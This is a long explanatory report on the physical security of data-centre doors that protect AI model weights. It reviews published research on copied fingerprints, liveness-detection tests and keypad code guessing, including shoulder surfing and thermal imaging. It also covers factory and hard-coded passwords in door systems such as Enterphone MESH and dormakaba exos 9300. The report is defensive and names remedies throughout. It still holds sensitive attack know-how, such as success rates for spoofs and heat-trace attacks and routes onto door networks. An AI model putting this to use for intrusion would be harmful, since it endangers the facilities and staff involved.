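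Enrolment needs as much supervision as entry. If an employee can register an object instead of a finger, anyone carrying it can open the door under that employee's name.

Brooks found the optical readers the weakest. The ultrasonic reader appeared the most secure of those he tested, although his abstract ranks capacitive sensors first and his list of devices includes none. He reports no success rates, and he tested one or two readers of each type, so he could not tell whether a result was due to the type of sensor or the quality of a particular product. The readers are also 16 years old.

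His other result may matter more to a data centre. He could open the cases of all four readers with common tools, and in two of them this exposed the circuit that releases the door, so an intruder would not need a fingerprint. Keeping the controller on the secure side of the wall, in a case that raises an alarm when opened, prevents this attack.

In 2020, Rascagneres and Ventura, two researchers at Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, tested copied fingerprints on consumer products: phones, laptops, a padlock and two encrypted USB drives. *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing* describes their work. They needed a print of the target's enrolled finger, which they took from the person directly, from another fingerprint sensor or from a photograph of a touched object. They tried their best copy 20 times on each device and report an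 average success rate of about 80 percent, with sensors bypassed at least once.

It is hard to tell what this 80 percent measures. If it is the share of devices that accepted the copy at least once in 20 tries, the chance on a single try could be as low as 8 percent, and a limit of five tries would cut the attacker's chance to about a third. If it is the share of tries that succeeded, a limit of five hardly helps, because almost every attacker would get in within five tries. Rascagneres and Ventura give 95 percent for a MacBook Pro, which is 19 tries out of 20, and they expected to unlock most devices before the tries ran out. Both facts suggest that the 80 percent is the share of tries that succeeded, which is the more worrying reading.

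The copied fingerprints never worked on five Windows 10 machines, the two USB drives or one Samsung phone. The operating system does the comparison on the Windows machines, and the same copy that failed there worked on the MacBook, so the matching software evidently matters as much as the sensor. The devices that rejected these copies might still accept others. The Samsung phone also rejected its rightful user more often than the other devices did, so its resistance may have come from a strict threshold or a poor sensor.

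The two researchers deliberately kept their budget low, but the work took months, and they concluded that their method could not produce a copy quickly on demand. An opportunist therefore could not use it, but a few months of work is not much for a group planning to steal weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

Their results also contradict Brooks's findings on sensor types. They had the most success fooling ultrasonic sensors, which he had found the strongest, and they found no type clearly better overall. Little evidence therefore supports advice such as "buy capacitive" or "avoid optical". Testing the exact model with its current software is much more useful.

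Shen and colleagues attacked matching software without having the target's print. Their program generated artificial prints, submitted them, and used the returned match scores to improve them. It succeeded in 97.78 percent of cases against the open-source program and 94.22 percent against a commercial one. The attack needs repeated attempts and sends images straight to the software, so these rates are poor evidence of what someone could do at a door with a guard nearby. It also needs the match scores, which is why a reader should report only "accepted" or "rejected" to the outside.

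Shen and colleagues also point out that a successful log-in usually resets the count of failures, so an attacker could spread his attempts over several days and let the rightful user's log-ins reset the count. NIST recommends this reset for the user's convenience. A door system can follow that advice and still log every failure, so that a guard can see that one employee's finger has failed 40 times in a week.

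### How testers measure detection, and what they find

A matcher compares two prints, while an artefact detector checks for signs that the object on the sensor is not a living finger. Detectors sometimes miss copies and sometimes reject real fingers. The most useful figure for a door is the share of copies that the whole system accepts, since a copy has to get past the detector and also match the stored template.

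The FIDO Alliance's laboratories test fingerprint systems with 15 people and 14 kinds of fake fingerprint, six simpler and eight more demanding. At the lower certification level, the system may accept no more than 15 percent of attacks with any one kind, and at the higher level no more than 7 percent. NIST also sets the limit at 7 percent, but it requires attack detection for faces and only recommends it for fingerprints. In a comment on the 2024 draft, which had allowed 15 percent, the face recognition company FaceTec asked NIST to make detection compulsory and set the limit at zero. No finite test can prove a rate of zero, but the objection to optional detection seems fair for a door that protects something valuable.

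Even 7 percent is generous to an attacker who may try again. NIST allows ten failures in a row if the system has detection that meets its requirements, and five if it doesn't. If each try with a copy had an independent 7 percent chance, ten tries would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.93^{10} \approx 0.52$$

Real tries are not independent, because a bad copy tends to fail every time and a good one tends to keep working. But the calculation still shows why the limit on tries should be considered together with the detection rate. NIST calls its limits upper bounds, and there is no reason to allow ten tries at a staffed door. With three tries, the same attacker would have about a 20 percent chance, and a guard would be on the way after the third. Rascagneres and Ventura found that limits varied widely. Apple allowed five tries, Samsung allowed 50 with pauses, and they made more than 70 on an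 Honor phone without reaching a limit.

The main public benchmark for detecting fake fingerprints is LivDet, a competition that has run about every two years since 2009. *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2022) found that error rates fell noticeably up to 2021. But *LivDet 2021 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (Casula, Micheletto and colleagues, 2021) reports that a new way of making fake fingerprints particularly hurt the results in that year's round, which drew 23 algorithms.

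The 2025 round was harder because entrants received no training data, so they couldn't tune their software to the test. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of three complete systems that combined detection with matching, using images from two optical scanners. The entrants were the Brazilian university UNIFESP and the companies JIIOV and Dermalog.

| System | Strangers accepted | Copies accepted | Rightful users rejected |
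|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFESP | 0.14% | 0.22% | 99.7% |
| JIIOV | 0.11% | 16.5% | 19.2% |
| Dermalog | 0.28% | 50.7% | 18.8% |

The UNIFESP system stopped almost every copy because it stopped almost everybody, including legitimate users. Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR* reports that a 2023 revision of the international testing standard introduced a measure to expose this sort of result by combining accepted copies with rejected users. Adding the two rates gives 99.9 for UNIFESP, 35.6 for JIIOV and 69.5 for Dermalog, where lower is better.

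None of the three would meet NIST's figures. Their false match rates were 11 to 28 times the limit, and even the best all-round system accepted more than twice the recommended share of copies. Three entries are too few to represent the market, and a manufacturer of door readers may do better with software tuned to its own sensor. Tuning can make a large difference. Dermalog's detector missed 96 percent of copies in one challenge but only 1 to 3 percent of the ordinary kinds in another, which looks more like a badly set threshold than an inability to recognise copies.

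Unfamiliar kinds of copy are harder to detect. JIIOV's complete system accepted about 5 percent of copies made in the usual way with the owner's cooperation. It accepted 26 percent on one scanner and 30 percent on the other when the organisers had reconstructed the print from traces the owner left on a surface, which is closer to what a thief would have to do. Prints obtained without direct contact made poorer copies in 2002, but in 2025 such copies were harder for detectors to catch.

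Orrù and colleagues also altered images of copies digitally to make detectors more likely to accept them. For one kind of copy, the share that JIIOV's detector missed rose from 31 to 78 percent, but the share that UNIFESP's detector missed fell from 27 to 1 percent. To use such an altered image, an attacker must be able to insert it between the sensor and the software. Where a central server does the comparison, NIST requires an authenticated and encrypted connection to the sensor, which blocks the obvious way to insert an image.

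Research from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) proposes a new detector but tests it on competition data from 2019 and 2021, so the results cannot show how well it detects newer copies. *BioMoTouch* (2026), a study of how people touch a phone screen, used only fake fingers that a commercial ZKTeco sensor had already accepted. It doesn't report how many fakes the sensor rejected, so it gives no success rate, but it confirms that a recent commercial sensor can still accept a copy.

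Copied fingerprints are hard to detect partly because developers have few examples for training detectors. Collecting real prints and copies is slow and raises privacy problems. *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation* (Abbas and Purnapatra, 2025) uses AI to produce images of both. These images may help developers train detectors on more variety, but they are less likely to help with a kind of copy that nobody has collected yet, because the generator also has to learn from examples.

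### A card, a guard and three tries

A manufacturer could fairly object that laboratory attacks are easier than real ones. Nobody watches the attackers, they can try as often as they like, and the fingerprint is usually the only obstacle. At a well-run door, an intruder would also need a valid card and a copy of the cardholder's correct finger, and would have to use both in front of a guard who reacts to the second or third failure.

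Requiring a card as well as a fingerprint means the reader compares the print with one template instead of searching 500, which nearly eliminates chance matches. It also forces an intruder to choose a victim in advance, and a print lifted from a glass may come from a finger the victim didn't enrol. NIST's guidelines allow biometrics only together with something the person holds.

The benefit of a guard is less certain. Common sense suggests that supervision helps, but none of the tests described above had anyone watching the reader. Brooks considered worn copies the most covert method he tried, partly because they stay fixed to the finger, so a guard several metres away may notice nothing odd. A guard who compares the visitor's face with the photograph on file probably adds more than one who watches the sensor, because a copied fingerprint doesn't change the visitor's face.

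The card and the fingerprint are also not fully independent factors, since a stolen card is likely to have its owner's fingerprints on it. An insider who runs enrolment can also register any fingerprint. A supervised reader behind a card check should stop opportunists and most criminals, but it would be rash to rely on it against a state-backed team that can steal a card, spend months copying the fingerprint and buy the same reader to practise on.

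### Stolen templates

Leaked fingerprints are harder to change than leaked passwords, which a company can replace the same day. A person whose fingerprint leaks has at most nine other fingers to use, and a thief who copies the whole database may well get prints from several of them. NIST does not consider fingerprints secret in any case, because people leave them on whatever they touch.

Shen and colleagues report that earlier researchers have reconstructed fingerprints from minutiae, the points recorded in a template, though an attacker must first break into a protected database to get them. This contradicts the claim, sometimes made by manufacturers, that nobody can recover a finger from its template. A stolen template may therefore lead to a working copy of the print, which may then be usable at every other site where the victim has enrolled the same finger.

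Template protection is a partial remedy for stolen templates. The system transforms the template using a replaceable key and stores only the result. After a theft, the operator cancels the old version and makes a new one from the same finger with a different key, so the stolen data no longer match anything on file. NIST says such schemes have limited availability. They also cannot help once a thief has the print itself, because a good copy of the finger will match the new template too.

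Where templates are stored determines how many people a single theft can expose. A central database makes it easier to enrol staff at several doors, but a break-in there exposes everyone, and flaws in the door system's software can allow one. If each template is on its owner's card, a lost card exposes one person. NIST therefore prefers comparison on a local device. It also wants systems to erase each new scan after use, a simple precaution that keeps the reader from gradually building up a second database, which may be unguarded.

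### Wet fingers and the way around the reader

Fingerprint readers can also fail to admit authorised people. Orrù and colleagues name moisture, dirt and marks left by earlier users as common causes of poor images. Worn skin is another cause, and wiping the sensor doesn't help. Testers call it a failure to acquire when a scan is too poor to compare, and a failure to enrol when the system cannot create a usable template.

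If 500 employees each pass a reader four times a day, and it wrongly rejects 5 percent of tries, the most that NIST recommends, it will reject 100 first tries a day. If the failures were random, five people a day would also fail a second try, and about one person every four days would fail a third, so a strict limit of three tries would lock out very few people.

But the same people tend to fail repeatedly. If ten of the 500 have worn fingertips, those ten will need another way in on most working days. NIST requires systems to offer a non-biometric alternative, and the FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that switches to a PIN or password after five failed transactions. These alternatives are sensible, since a technician with dry hands still needs to get in, but an intruder can use them too. He can fail on purpose or tell the guard that he has cut his finger, and a guard who hears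 this from real employees every morning will probably believe him.

Making the reader stricter can therefore weaken the entrance. A higher threshold or a stricter detector stops more copies, but it also makes more employees use the alternative, until using it attracts no attention. At the better LivDet systems' rejection rate of about 19 percent, 380 of the 2,000 daily entries would fail on the first try. Staff would soon prop the door open or share whatever gets them through.

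Enrolling a second finger for each person helps, but it also gives a stranger one more template to match. For people whose prints never work, a different biometric reader or a guard who checks the card and the face can keep security at roughly the same standard. Many entrances instead have a keypad as the fallback, which lets anyone who knows a code avoid the fingerprint check.

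## How do keypad codes become known?

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so an intruder who makes five guesses at a random one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{5}{10{,}000} = 0.05\ \text{percent}$$

A stranger who tries five fingers against one cardholder's template at a good fingerprint reader has about the same chance. A keypad is therefore a reasonable fallback for as long as the code stays secret. People give codes away by choosing predictable ones, typing them in view of others, leaving traces on the keys and telling colleagues. (Some codes were never secret, because the manufacturer set them or the door software exposes them, but that is a separate problem.)

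If four keys on an old keypad are shinier than the other six, a four-digit code must use each of those keys once, and the intruder only has to find the order. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, so five guesses succeed 21 percent of the time, about 400 times as often as on a keypad with no visible wear. If only three keys are worn, the code is slightly harder to guess, because the intruder can't tell which digit repeats. Mowery, Meiklejohn and Savage (2011), in *Heat of the Moment*, count 36 possible codes for three keys and 14 for two.

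| Code | What the intruder knows | Codes left | Success in five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four digits | Nothing | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Four digits | The four keys used | 24 | 21% |
| Four digits | The three keys used | 36 | 14% |
| Four digits | The two keys used | 14 | 36% |
| Six digits | Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0.0005% |
| Six digits | The six keys used | 720 | 0.7% |

Wear on the keys helps reveal a code only if most people type the same one. If 500 employees each have their own random code, they wear all ten keys about equally.

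### Codes that people choose

People rarely choose codes at random. Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson (2012), in *A birthday present every eleven wallets?*, estimated how easily a thief could guess a bank card's code. No collection of real bank codes was public, so they looked for patterns in nearly 1.8 million four-digit sequences from leaked passwords and about 200,000 phone unlock codes. They then asked bank customers which pattern their code followed, and 805 answered.

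Six guesses would find an estimated 1.9 percent of bank codes and 12.4 percent of phone codes, compared with 0.06 percent of random codes. A likely reason the bank codes were harder to guess than the phone codes is that about 40 percent of the bank customers were still using a code that a bank had assigned to them.

Dates were the most common basis for the other bank codes. A thief who knew the customer's date of birth would guess the code within six tries 8.2 percent of the time. If the bank refused the 100 most popular codes, that rate would fall only to 5.6 percent, while a thief who didn't know the date would succeed 0.24 percent of the time. This matters for a data centre because an intruder targeting a particular technician can probably find her birthday online.

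Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) collected new codes for *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed* instead of relying on leaked ones. They had 1,220 people choose a code on their own phones, 851 with four digits and 369 with six, and simulated an attacker who tries the most popular codes first.

| Guesses | Chosen four-digit codes found | Chosen six-digit codes found | Random four-digit codes found |
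|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6% | 6.5% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 7.6% | 8.9% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 16.2% | 13.3% | 1% |

The differences between four-digit and six-digit codes were not statistically significant. Two extra digits should make a code 100 times harder to guess, but people seem to have fewer memorable six-digit numbers and so choose the same few sequences.

Warnings did little good. iPhones show a warning for 274 common four-digit codes but let the user keep them, and 68 percent of the participants who saw this warning ignored it. When Markert and colleagues blocked 2,740 codes, 100 guesses found only 1 percent of the codes people chose instead. But these participants needed an average of three attempts and 25 seconds to choose an acceptable code, compared with 8 seconds for people who could choose freely. The researchers suggest blocking about a tenth of all codes as a compromise.

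Assigning random codes can give a door system the same benefit with less annoyance. The objection is that people forget them or write them down. According to Bonneau and colleagues, cash machine codes have four digits partly because the engineer John Shepherd-Barron's wife couldn't remember six random digits. Staff who type a code several times a day will probably learn it within a week, but those who visit the data hall twice a year won't.

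Neither study covers door codes. If a facilities manager picks a code to be easy for 60 people to remember, it is unlikely to be better than the codes people choose for their phones.

### Watching someone type

A random code is just as easy to watch someone type as a predictable one. People are usually advised to cover the typing hand with the other hand, and *Hand Me Your PIN!* (2021) tested this advice. Fifty-eight people entered 5,800 five-digit codes on a simulated cash machine while covering their hands. Within three tries, software that analysed the videos found 30 percent of five-digit codes and 41 percent of four-digit codes. Random guessing would find 0.03 percent of the four-digit codes. The software did about four times as well on five-digit codes as people who watched the same kind of video. The attack remained possible even when the keypad was completely covered.

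A camera may be able to capture a code without seeing the hand. *Watch and Crack* (Orenbach and Wool, 2026) cites a system called ArmSpy++ that works from behind the victim, using changes in arm posture, with a reported accuracy of 83.1 percent within three tries. That figure comes from research on cash machines and payment terminals. People move differently at a wall-mounted keypad, so the accuracy at a door could be higher or lower.

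Orenbach and Wool recorded 16 people typing passwords on phones, using ordinary-looking smart glasses of a type that sold more than 7 million units in 2025. Videos taken from up to 1.8 metres away narrowed the possibilities enough that a computer could try all the remaining ones in hours or days, for human-chosen passwords of up to 16 characters. No door should allow that many guesses, but a door code is far shorter than those passwords and the keys are much larger than a phone's, so a video should leave far fewer possibilities to try. The glasses have a light that blinks while they record, but a guard across the lobby could easily miss it, so banning camera glasses near the readers seems more dependable.

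A colleague or a regular visitor also gets more than one chance to see the code entered. Aviv and Wolf (2017), in *Towards Baselines for Shoulder Surfing on Mobile Authentication*, showed 1,173 people videos of phones being unlocked. For swipe patterns that left no line on the screen, viewers worked out the pattern 35.3 percent of the time after one observation and 52.1 percent after more than one.

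Even the rhythm of the keystrokes reveals something about the code. *PILOT* (2019) reports an attack based on typing videos that recovered codes 26 times as often as random guessing. If the same factor held for five tries at a door, the intruder's chance would rise from 0.05 to 1.3 percent. Rhythm reveals much less than a view of the hand, but switching off the keypad's beeps costs nothing.

### Heat on the keys

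A finger warms the key it presses, and a thermal camera can detect that warmth after the person has left. Mowery and colleagues had 21 people type random four-digit codes on a plastic bank keypad with rubber keys. A minute later, software could still identify the full set of keys for about half the codes, while a person looking at the images could do so for 20 to 30 percent. The order was much harder to recover. *Thermanator* (2018), a later study of computer keyboards, reports less success for the attacker in the same experiment, with 80 percent of keys correct immediately, 60 percent after 30 seconds and 40 percent after a minute, and the exact code recovered less than 10 percent of the time.

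Knowing which keys were pressed helps an intruder even without knowing their order. If the camera identifies the right four keys half the time and five guesses then succeed 21 percent of the time, the intruder gets in on about one attempt in ten. For a six-digit code, the same calculation gives 0.35 percent, assuming the heat reveals nothing about the order. Sometimes it does reveal something, because the first key pressed has had the longest to cool. *ThermoSecure* (Alotaibi, Williamson and Khamis, 2022) cites a study of cash machine keypads that tracked the cooling from frame to frame and reached 26.7 percent accuracy on six-digit codes.

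Real door locks are also vulnerable to thermal imaging. Wodo and Hanzlik (2016), in *Thermal Imaging Attacks on Keypad Security Systems*, filmed combination locks after an authorised person had gone in. They could easily read the digits after 30 seconds, and also their order if they filmed sooner. They give no success rates, so their work shows that the attack is possible on a door but not how reliable it is.

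Alotaibi and her co-authors tested computer keyboards using software that ranks likely passwords. The Independent reports success rates of 86 percent within 20 seconds of typing, 76 percent within 30 seconds and 62 percent after a minute. Longer passwords were harder to guess, but the average success rate was still 55 percent for sixteen symbols, compared with 92 percent for six. The type of plastic mattered more than length. The attack recovered 52 percent of passwords typed on keys made of ABS, a common plastic, but only 14 percent of those typed on PBT keys. People who hunted for each key were also easier to attack than fast typists, which is a concern for door keypads, where most people probably use one finger.

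More recent work has concentrated on the conditions in which thermal attacks are carried out. *Limits of thermal camera keylogging side channel attacks*, a thesis completed in November 2024, adds more than 50,000 thermal images and examines room temperature, humidity, key material and typing speed.

The cost of equipment used to be the main obstacle. The camera in the 2011 experiment cost about $17,950, but by 2022 a basic one cost under $150, according to Alotaibi and colleagues.

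Metal keys are the simplest remedy. Mowery and colleagues got almost nothing from a metal keypad in a few trials, and Wodo and Hanzlik failed on metal cash machine keys even after someone had held two fingers on the machine for a minute. They also found that tampering with the surface beforehand can undo this protection, so guards should inspect and wipe metal keypads too. On plastic keys, users can hide the code by resting a palm on the whole pad after typing, which warms every key, but they have to remember to do it every time. Placing the keypad inside an entry vestibule keeps passers-by away, though the next person in the queue may still reach it while the keys are warm.

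### One code for everybody

Many doors have a single code that everyone types. A shared code is cheap and needs no enrolment, and it may be good enough for a cleaning cupboard. At the door of a data hall it has several serious faults, even if the code is random and nobody films someone typing it.

The log can only record that someone typed the code, so an investigator who finds a drive missing has no list of suspects. The code also spreads by word of mouth. A technician gives it to a contractor who has forgotten his card, the contractor passes it to his replacement, and neither feels he has breached security. In the survey by Bonneau and colleagues, 53 percent of people had shared their bank card code, almost always with a partner or relative. People presumably take less care of a code that protects their employer's property. In the same survey, 6.3 percent had used their bank code as an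 entry code for a building, so anyone who learns one may have the other.

A shared code keeps working after people leave. If 60 people know a code that changes every January, and a fifth of them leave each year (invented figures), 12 former employees will know the current code by December. Changing it after each departure means telling the remaining staff a new number about once a month, and some of them will write it down near the door.

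Sharing also multiplies the chances to observe the code. Sixty people who each enter four times a day type it 240 times. If an observer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it each time, the code would leak with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{240} \approx 21\ \text{percent}$$

every day. Mowery and colleagues make a related point about heat: at a cash machine each customer types something different, while at a door nearly everyone presses the same keys.

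Giving each person a code lets the log record whose code was used and lets the administrator cancel one code when its owner leaves. Without a card, however, it makes guessing much easier, because a guess can match anyone's code, just as a search of all stored fingerprints can falsely match anyone's. If 500 people have different four-digit codes, one guess in 20 opens the door, and five guesses succeed about 23 percent of the time. Six-digit codes reduce the chance for five guesses to 0.25 percent, and requiring a card first reduces it to 0.05 percent even with four digits. However, iTnews' *Cheap thermal imagers can steal user PINs* reports that the security firm Sec-Tec defeated door locks that required both a card and a code by using a thermal camera and a cloned card.

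### Lockouts

All the figures for five guesses assume that something prevents a sixth. Sec-Tec told iTnews that few devices limited the number of guesses. Without a limit, an intruder who takes five seconds per guess needs two minutes to test all 24 orders of four known, different digits and about 14 hours to test all 10,000 four-digit codes.

A limit on attempts that resets every night is weak once an attacker knows which keys the code uses. At five attempts a day, trying all 24 orders of four different digits takes five days, while trying all 720 orders of six takes 144. Guards therefore need a running total of failed attempts, as with fingerprint readers, and staff should replace both a worn keypad and its code.

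Anyone can trigger a lockout on a keypad without a card reader. The system can't link failed attempts to a particular person, so it has to block entry for everyone. A passer-by can therefore shut out the whole night shift by entering a few wrong codes. An intruder can do the same every evening until the guards switch the lockout off or start opening the door by hand for anyone who looks familiar. If people must present a card before entering a code, the failures count against that card and everyone else can still get in.

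A temporary pause does less harm than a lockout that only an administrator can clear, but it has to last longer than guards take to reach the door. If an alarm sounds after the fifth failure and guards need four minutes to arrive, a one-minute pause gives the intruder time for at least ten more guesses. Together with the first five, these would cover more than half of the 24 possible orders. A ten-minute pause would prevent any further guesses before the guards arrive. Phones impose longer waits because no guard is coming. Markert and colleagues found that ten guesses on an iPhone took over an hour and a half.

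### Hoods, scrambled digits and duress codes

A hood over the keypad is worth having because it is cheap and blocks cameras above and beside the keypad. It doesn't stop someone from reading the code from heat left on the keys, and the results for covered hands suggest that good software can still work out the code from video if the arm or part of the hand is visible.

A scrambled keypad shows the digits on a small display and rearranges them for every entry, so finger positions, wear and heat reveal nothing useful to someone who hasn't seen the arrangement. The display must be readable only from directly in front, or an observer can read the digits too. *IllusionPIN* (2017) proposes a phone keypad that blends two images, so that people near the screen and people further away see different digits. Its tests used phones and simulated observers, so they are only indirect evidence for doors.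 Scrambling also slows every entry, because people can't type from habit, and people who find the keys by touch can't use it.

None of this helps an employee whom someone is threatening. For that case some systems accept a duress code, a second code that opens the door as usual and silently alerts the guards. The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose staff make 2,000 entries a day, 1 percent of them contain one wrong digit, and each person's duress code differs from the normal four-digit code by one digit. There are 36 ways to get one digit wrong, so if all are equally likely, the number of accidental duress alarms is

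$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.01}{36} \approx 0.56\ \text{a day}$$

or about one every two days, enough for guards to stop taking them seriously. A duress code that differs in several digits largely avoids the problem, but it is harder to remember under threat, and 16 percent of the bank customers surveyed by Bonneau and colleagues had at some point forgotten even their ordinary code. Staff would have to practise with it, and guards would have to know in advance how to respond without letting the attacker see that an alarm has gone off.

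## What happens when door systems keep their factory passwords?

Manufacturers ship many door systems with a password already set so that the installer can log in for the first time. If nobody changes it, anyone who has read the manual can log in too. This is called a default credential, a password, code or key that the manufacturer sets and that is identical or predictable across devices. An intruder who knows it doesn't need to film a keypad or copy a fingerprint, and a limit on wrong guesses won't stop him.

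A hard-coded credential is one that the manufacturer has written into the software. Owners can replace a default password at any time, but they usually can't change a hard-coded one, which normally stays until the manufacturer issues an update. They may not know it exists. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59107* (2026), an entry in the flaw database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a tool for updating door controllers that contained a fixed password for unpacking encrypted updates. The same password worked for several versions.

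The most valuable password in a door system is the one for managing the central server. An intruder who has it can enrol his own fingerprint and give himself access to the data hall. The reader will then accept him without a false match or a forged print, and the log will record an ordinary entry by an authorised person.

In the earlier example of guards racing an intruder to a rack, if one door system controls both the entrance and the cage, an intruder with its management password can open both without delay, however good their readers are. Even if the fence sensor detects him, only 90 seconds of delay remain, so the guards, who need 240 seconds, arrive two and a half minutes late.

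### The Enterphone MESH panels

In *Breaking into dozens of apartments in five minutes*, Daigle describes noticing an Enterphone MESH entry panel on an apartment building and looking up its manual on his phone. The product is now owned by Hirsch. The manual listed the factory login with a note that owners should change it, but no instructions for doing so. The first such system he found on the internet accepted that login.

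He then checked the systems of this type listed by a search engine for internet-connected devices. Of 659 systems, 89 (about 14 percent) appeared to accept the factory login, 71 of them in Canada. Most of the records were old, but among systems seen online in the past year, the share was 43 percent. His check counted a system as open unless it returned the usual message for a failed login, so it could have wrongly counted a few systems with unusual error pages. The 43 percent also covers only buildings whose managers had put the panel on the public internet, and such managers are probably less careful about passwords than most.

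An intruder who logged in could use an override function to unlock any entrance. He could register new key fobs, disable existing ones and change which floors they opened. He could also see residents' full names, flat numbers and phone numbers, and a log going back several years of every time a flat's fob opened an entrance or worked a lift. Daigle points out that an intruder could use this log to work out when a particular resident usually comes home.

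Daigle contacted Hirsch on 27 December 2024, a week after finding the problem. A month later the company replied that these systems still had their factory password, against the manufacturer's recommendation to change it. Daigle asked whether Hirsch had warned the owners, but had received no answer by the time he published his findings on 15 February 2025.

*CVE-2025-26793 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), includes the supplier's view and two facts that weaken it. The system doesn't prompt the administrator to change the password during set-up, and changing it takes many steps. The entry lists a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible, from MITRE, the non-profit organisation that supplied the entry. NIST had not added its own assessment.

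Neither Daigle nor NVD reports a burglary, but a short newsletter item in Toronto Condo News (2019) describes a series of break-ins at a residential community that had never changed the factory passcode of its entry phone. The item points out that former employees and people with old installation manuals may also know such codes.

The 43 percent figure can't be applied to data centres, which are unlikely to use apartment entry panels or put their door controls on the public internet. The underlying weakness still applies, because one login controls every door and the system works normally with the factory password, so nothing prompts anyone to check it. An intruder could also use a data centre's door log to see when the night shift is smallest and which technicians enter the data hall, and then choose whose card to steal.

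### A door system from a former office

The second case involves Exos 9300, a door system from the Swiss company dormakaba that is much closer to what a data centre might use. Its users are mainly large European enterprises, including industrial and service companies, logistics firms, energy providers and airport operators. According to SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms*, dormakaba said that flaws in the system potentially affected a few thousand customers, a small subset of whom have high security requirements.

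Independent researchers rarely get to test such systems, because the equipment is expensive and used parts often won't run without licensed software. Stockenreitner and Schober were able to because their employer, SEC Consult, had chosen an exos system for its new Vienna office in 2017 and moved out in 2023. They dismantled the unused system and rebuilt it as a test environment with a server, software, electronic locks and a biometric terminal. Their goal was to find out whether its flaws could let someone into the areas it protected, and they soon achieved it. They eventually found more than 20 flaws.

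*Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in dormakaba Kaba exos 9300*, by Stockenreitner and Schober, describes flaws in the door system's central server. The server answered some network requests without requiring a login, so an intruder could obtain the access rights and keypad code that went with a card, or add false entries to the access log, dated in the past or the future. The software also contained four hard-coded accounts with permission to open doors. Another flaw let an intruder falsify the door status on the guards' screens.

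The controllers had a similar problem, an unsafe factory setting that has the same effect on the doors as a factory password. *CVE-2025-59097*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team (CERT.hr), explains that by default the controllers accept a complete new configuration without authentication, unless someone switches on the available protection.

Attackers could steal keypad codes from several places besides the server's replies. The central database stored the codes with weak encryption, using the same key in every installation. Older controllers also held codes in a local database that an intruder on the network could read without logging in. One model of keypad came off the wall without tools, and the two researchers showed that a device hidden behind it could transmit each code as someone typed it. A long random code does not prevent any of these thefts. Requiring a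 card as a second factor also helps little when one server stores the records for checking both the card and the code.

### How an attacker would reach the controllers

SecurityWeek quotes dormakaba as saying that an attacker would first need access to the customer's network or hardware, and so could exploit the flaws only from within the customer's "own protected network". Dormakaba is right that an attacker would need access first. Of the 20 attacks and weaknesses for which Stockenreitner and Schober list prerequisites, 12 require network access, three require physical access to a device, and most of the others require access to the server. But the researchers found that the network was often poorly protected, and they describe four ways to get into it.

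| Way onto the door network | What Stockenreitner and Schober observed | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A biometric reader outside the door | Readers wired straight into the internal network | Wiring that reaches only a controller on the secure side |
| A controller in a visitor area | Controllers for all zones on one network in almost all installations | Separate networks for separate zones |
| A controller on the wrong side of the wall | Several cases, including one under benches at a large European airport | Moving it to the secure side |
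| The public internet | A few dozen controllers online | Removing the connection |

Companies usually add a biometric reader to make a door safer, but in several places it had made the door less safe, since anyone who took the reader off the wall could reach the network behind it. Stockenreitner and Schober say this applies to almost all manufacturers. A fingerprint reader therefore needs separate assessments of how well it recognises fingers and what its cable connects to.

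The controllers on the internet appeared in clusters, mostly in Spain and the Netherlands and sometimes in Switzerland. The two researchers suspect that customers or dormakaba's partners misconfigured them, or that they were forgotten test systems. They think test systems are the most likely explanation because the controllers were clustered. They told dormakaba about the devices immediately.

The manufacturer told SecurityWeek that it knew of no one who had exploited the flaws. That is only mildly reassuring, because an intruder could have forged the log, and a door opened by a network command shows no damage. None of the published accounts connects the flaws with a break-in at an AI data centre.

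### Updates that need work by hand

SEC Consult first wrote to dormakaba on 2 April 2024. Its first two messages went unanswered, but Stockenreitner and Schober found the cooperation exceptionally good once it had reached the right people. The manufacturer repaired the flaws over the next year and a half, and dormakaba's *Security Advisories* (2026) lists the three notices it published on 26 January 2026. heise online's *Access control systems* quotes dormakaba's explanation for the delay, which was that it had released the repairs gradually in its standard updates after field tests with selected customers. Some caution is reasonable, since a faulty update could lock staff out of a whole site. But customers who postponed a routine update during those months had no public warning of the flaws it repaired.

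According to heise online, customers have to fix two of the serious server flaws by hand in addition to installing the update. One of these flaws is a database password that an intruder could work out. Some of the older controllers cannot encrypt connections to their settings page, and Stockenreitner and Schober advise replacing them as soon as possible. Owners of newer controllers should ask their dormakaba partner which manual steps remain, whether anyone has applied the current hardening guide, and how to turn on the setting that makes the server and the controllers verify each other's identity.

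### Safes with a second code

A developer that keeps an offline backup of its weights may store the drives in a safe. Many electronic safe locks have a second code that the owner didn't choose. Manufacturers call it a reset code, and it is meant to let an owner who has lost the normal code open the safe. It is closer to a hard-coded credential than to a default one, because changing the normal code doesn't remove it.

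US Senator Ron Wyden wrote to the director of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, asking the agency to warn American businesses about backdoor codes to commercial locks (Wyden, 2024). According to *Wyden Urges NCSC to Warn Public About Backdoor Codes to Commercial Locks* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2024), three companies make the vast majority of electronic safe locks used in the United States: SECURAM Systems of China, the American company Sargent and Greenleaf, and dormakaba.

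The US Defense Department's written answers, attached to the letter, show that the government's specification for locks that guard classified information rules out reset codes. It does so through general requirements against covert and surreptitious entry. The specification does not mention the codes, because banning them explicitly would have meant identifying other covert ways in as well. Wyden complains that this left businesses unaware of a risk that the government had removed from its own safes.

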